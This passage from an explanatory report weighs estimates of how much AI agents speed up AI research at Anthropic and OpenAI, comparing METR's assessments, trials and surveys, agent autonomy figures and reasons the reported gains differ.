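In April 2026, Anthropic said the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, in a passage that Kwa quotes. In July, it concluded that its newer model, Opus 5, also did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

These statements don't rule out Kwa's estimate, because progress in AI also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

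speed of progress = researcher uplift^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays the same, a researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77. Doubling the speed of progress would require an uplift of about 3.5. If Rush's more sceptical numbers are right, progress is only about 1.3 times as fast.

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic gave a higher estimate, concluding that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Anthropic's own estimate, in its report on Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, was at least 1.5.

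METR's central estimate doesn't show that AI alone doubled the rate of progress. If AI caused between half and all of the increase from 1 to 2, it would have made progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's estimate also relies partly on unreleased models. thezvi acknowledges that, using only public models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

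The assessment measures progress largely through models' benchmark scores, which can rise because of better research, more computing power or both. Its results therefore can't be converted into the time a developer saves on a bug fix.

### How much human help do the agents need?

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The 26% doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Even if it were 26% of all working hours and those hours fell to zero, output per hour would rise by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35.

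OpenAI reports that, over the six months to July 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Success on a long task is therefore weak evidence that the agent worked alone. But an intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, and OpenAI doesn't report how much time people spent.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. This figure measures only how long agents run, so a day spent on a failed experiment counts as much as a day spent fixing a serious bug. OpenAI also reports more experiments per researcher, but notes that its computing power had grown too. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

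### How much of the gap is real?

Much of the gap between the largest figures and the trial results comes from measuring different quantities. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code corresponds to a research uplift of about 2.5 on Kwa's central estimate, and to progress about 1.7 times as fast if computing power stays the same. The median in METR's survey is 3 for speed but between 1.4 and 2 for value.

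Respondents overstating their gains could account for the rest of the gap in the survey. Developers in METR's first trial believed their uplift was 1.25, but it was measured at 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated their value uplift by the same factor, the true medians would be about 0.9 to 1.3, close to the results of METR's second experiment. Nobody has measured these respondents' actual gains, though, and people may have become better at judging them. The errors in the transcript estimates also mostly inflate the gain, because the model tends to overestimate how long the work would take by hand and the data include only work for which people chose to use an agent.

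Some of the larger gains may be real but missing from the trials. In METR's second experiment, developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. In the transcript study, the person with the highest savings factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR thinks that measuring the time spent on each issue separately can miss the benefit of running agents in parallel. But the extra work that people do this way may be less valuable.

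A trial can also miss time that AI saves for colleagues. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A trial that timed only the researchers who needed help would not count the time saved for the colleagues who used to help them.

Newer tools also explain some of the difference. In METR's pilot with a fixed task, people using Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6. Reports from mid-2026 should therefore show larger gains than an experiment that began in August 2025, even if everyone judged their own speed accurately.

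METR suggests checking its transcript method against a randomised trial. If the same developers took part in both, researchers could compare the transcript estimate, such as a savings factor of 4, with the time those developers actually saved on tasks they had chosen in advance. The trial would also need to let them run several agents at once, or it would again leave out the gains from working in parallel.
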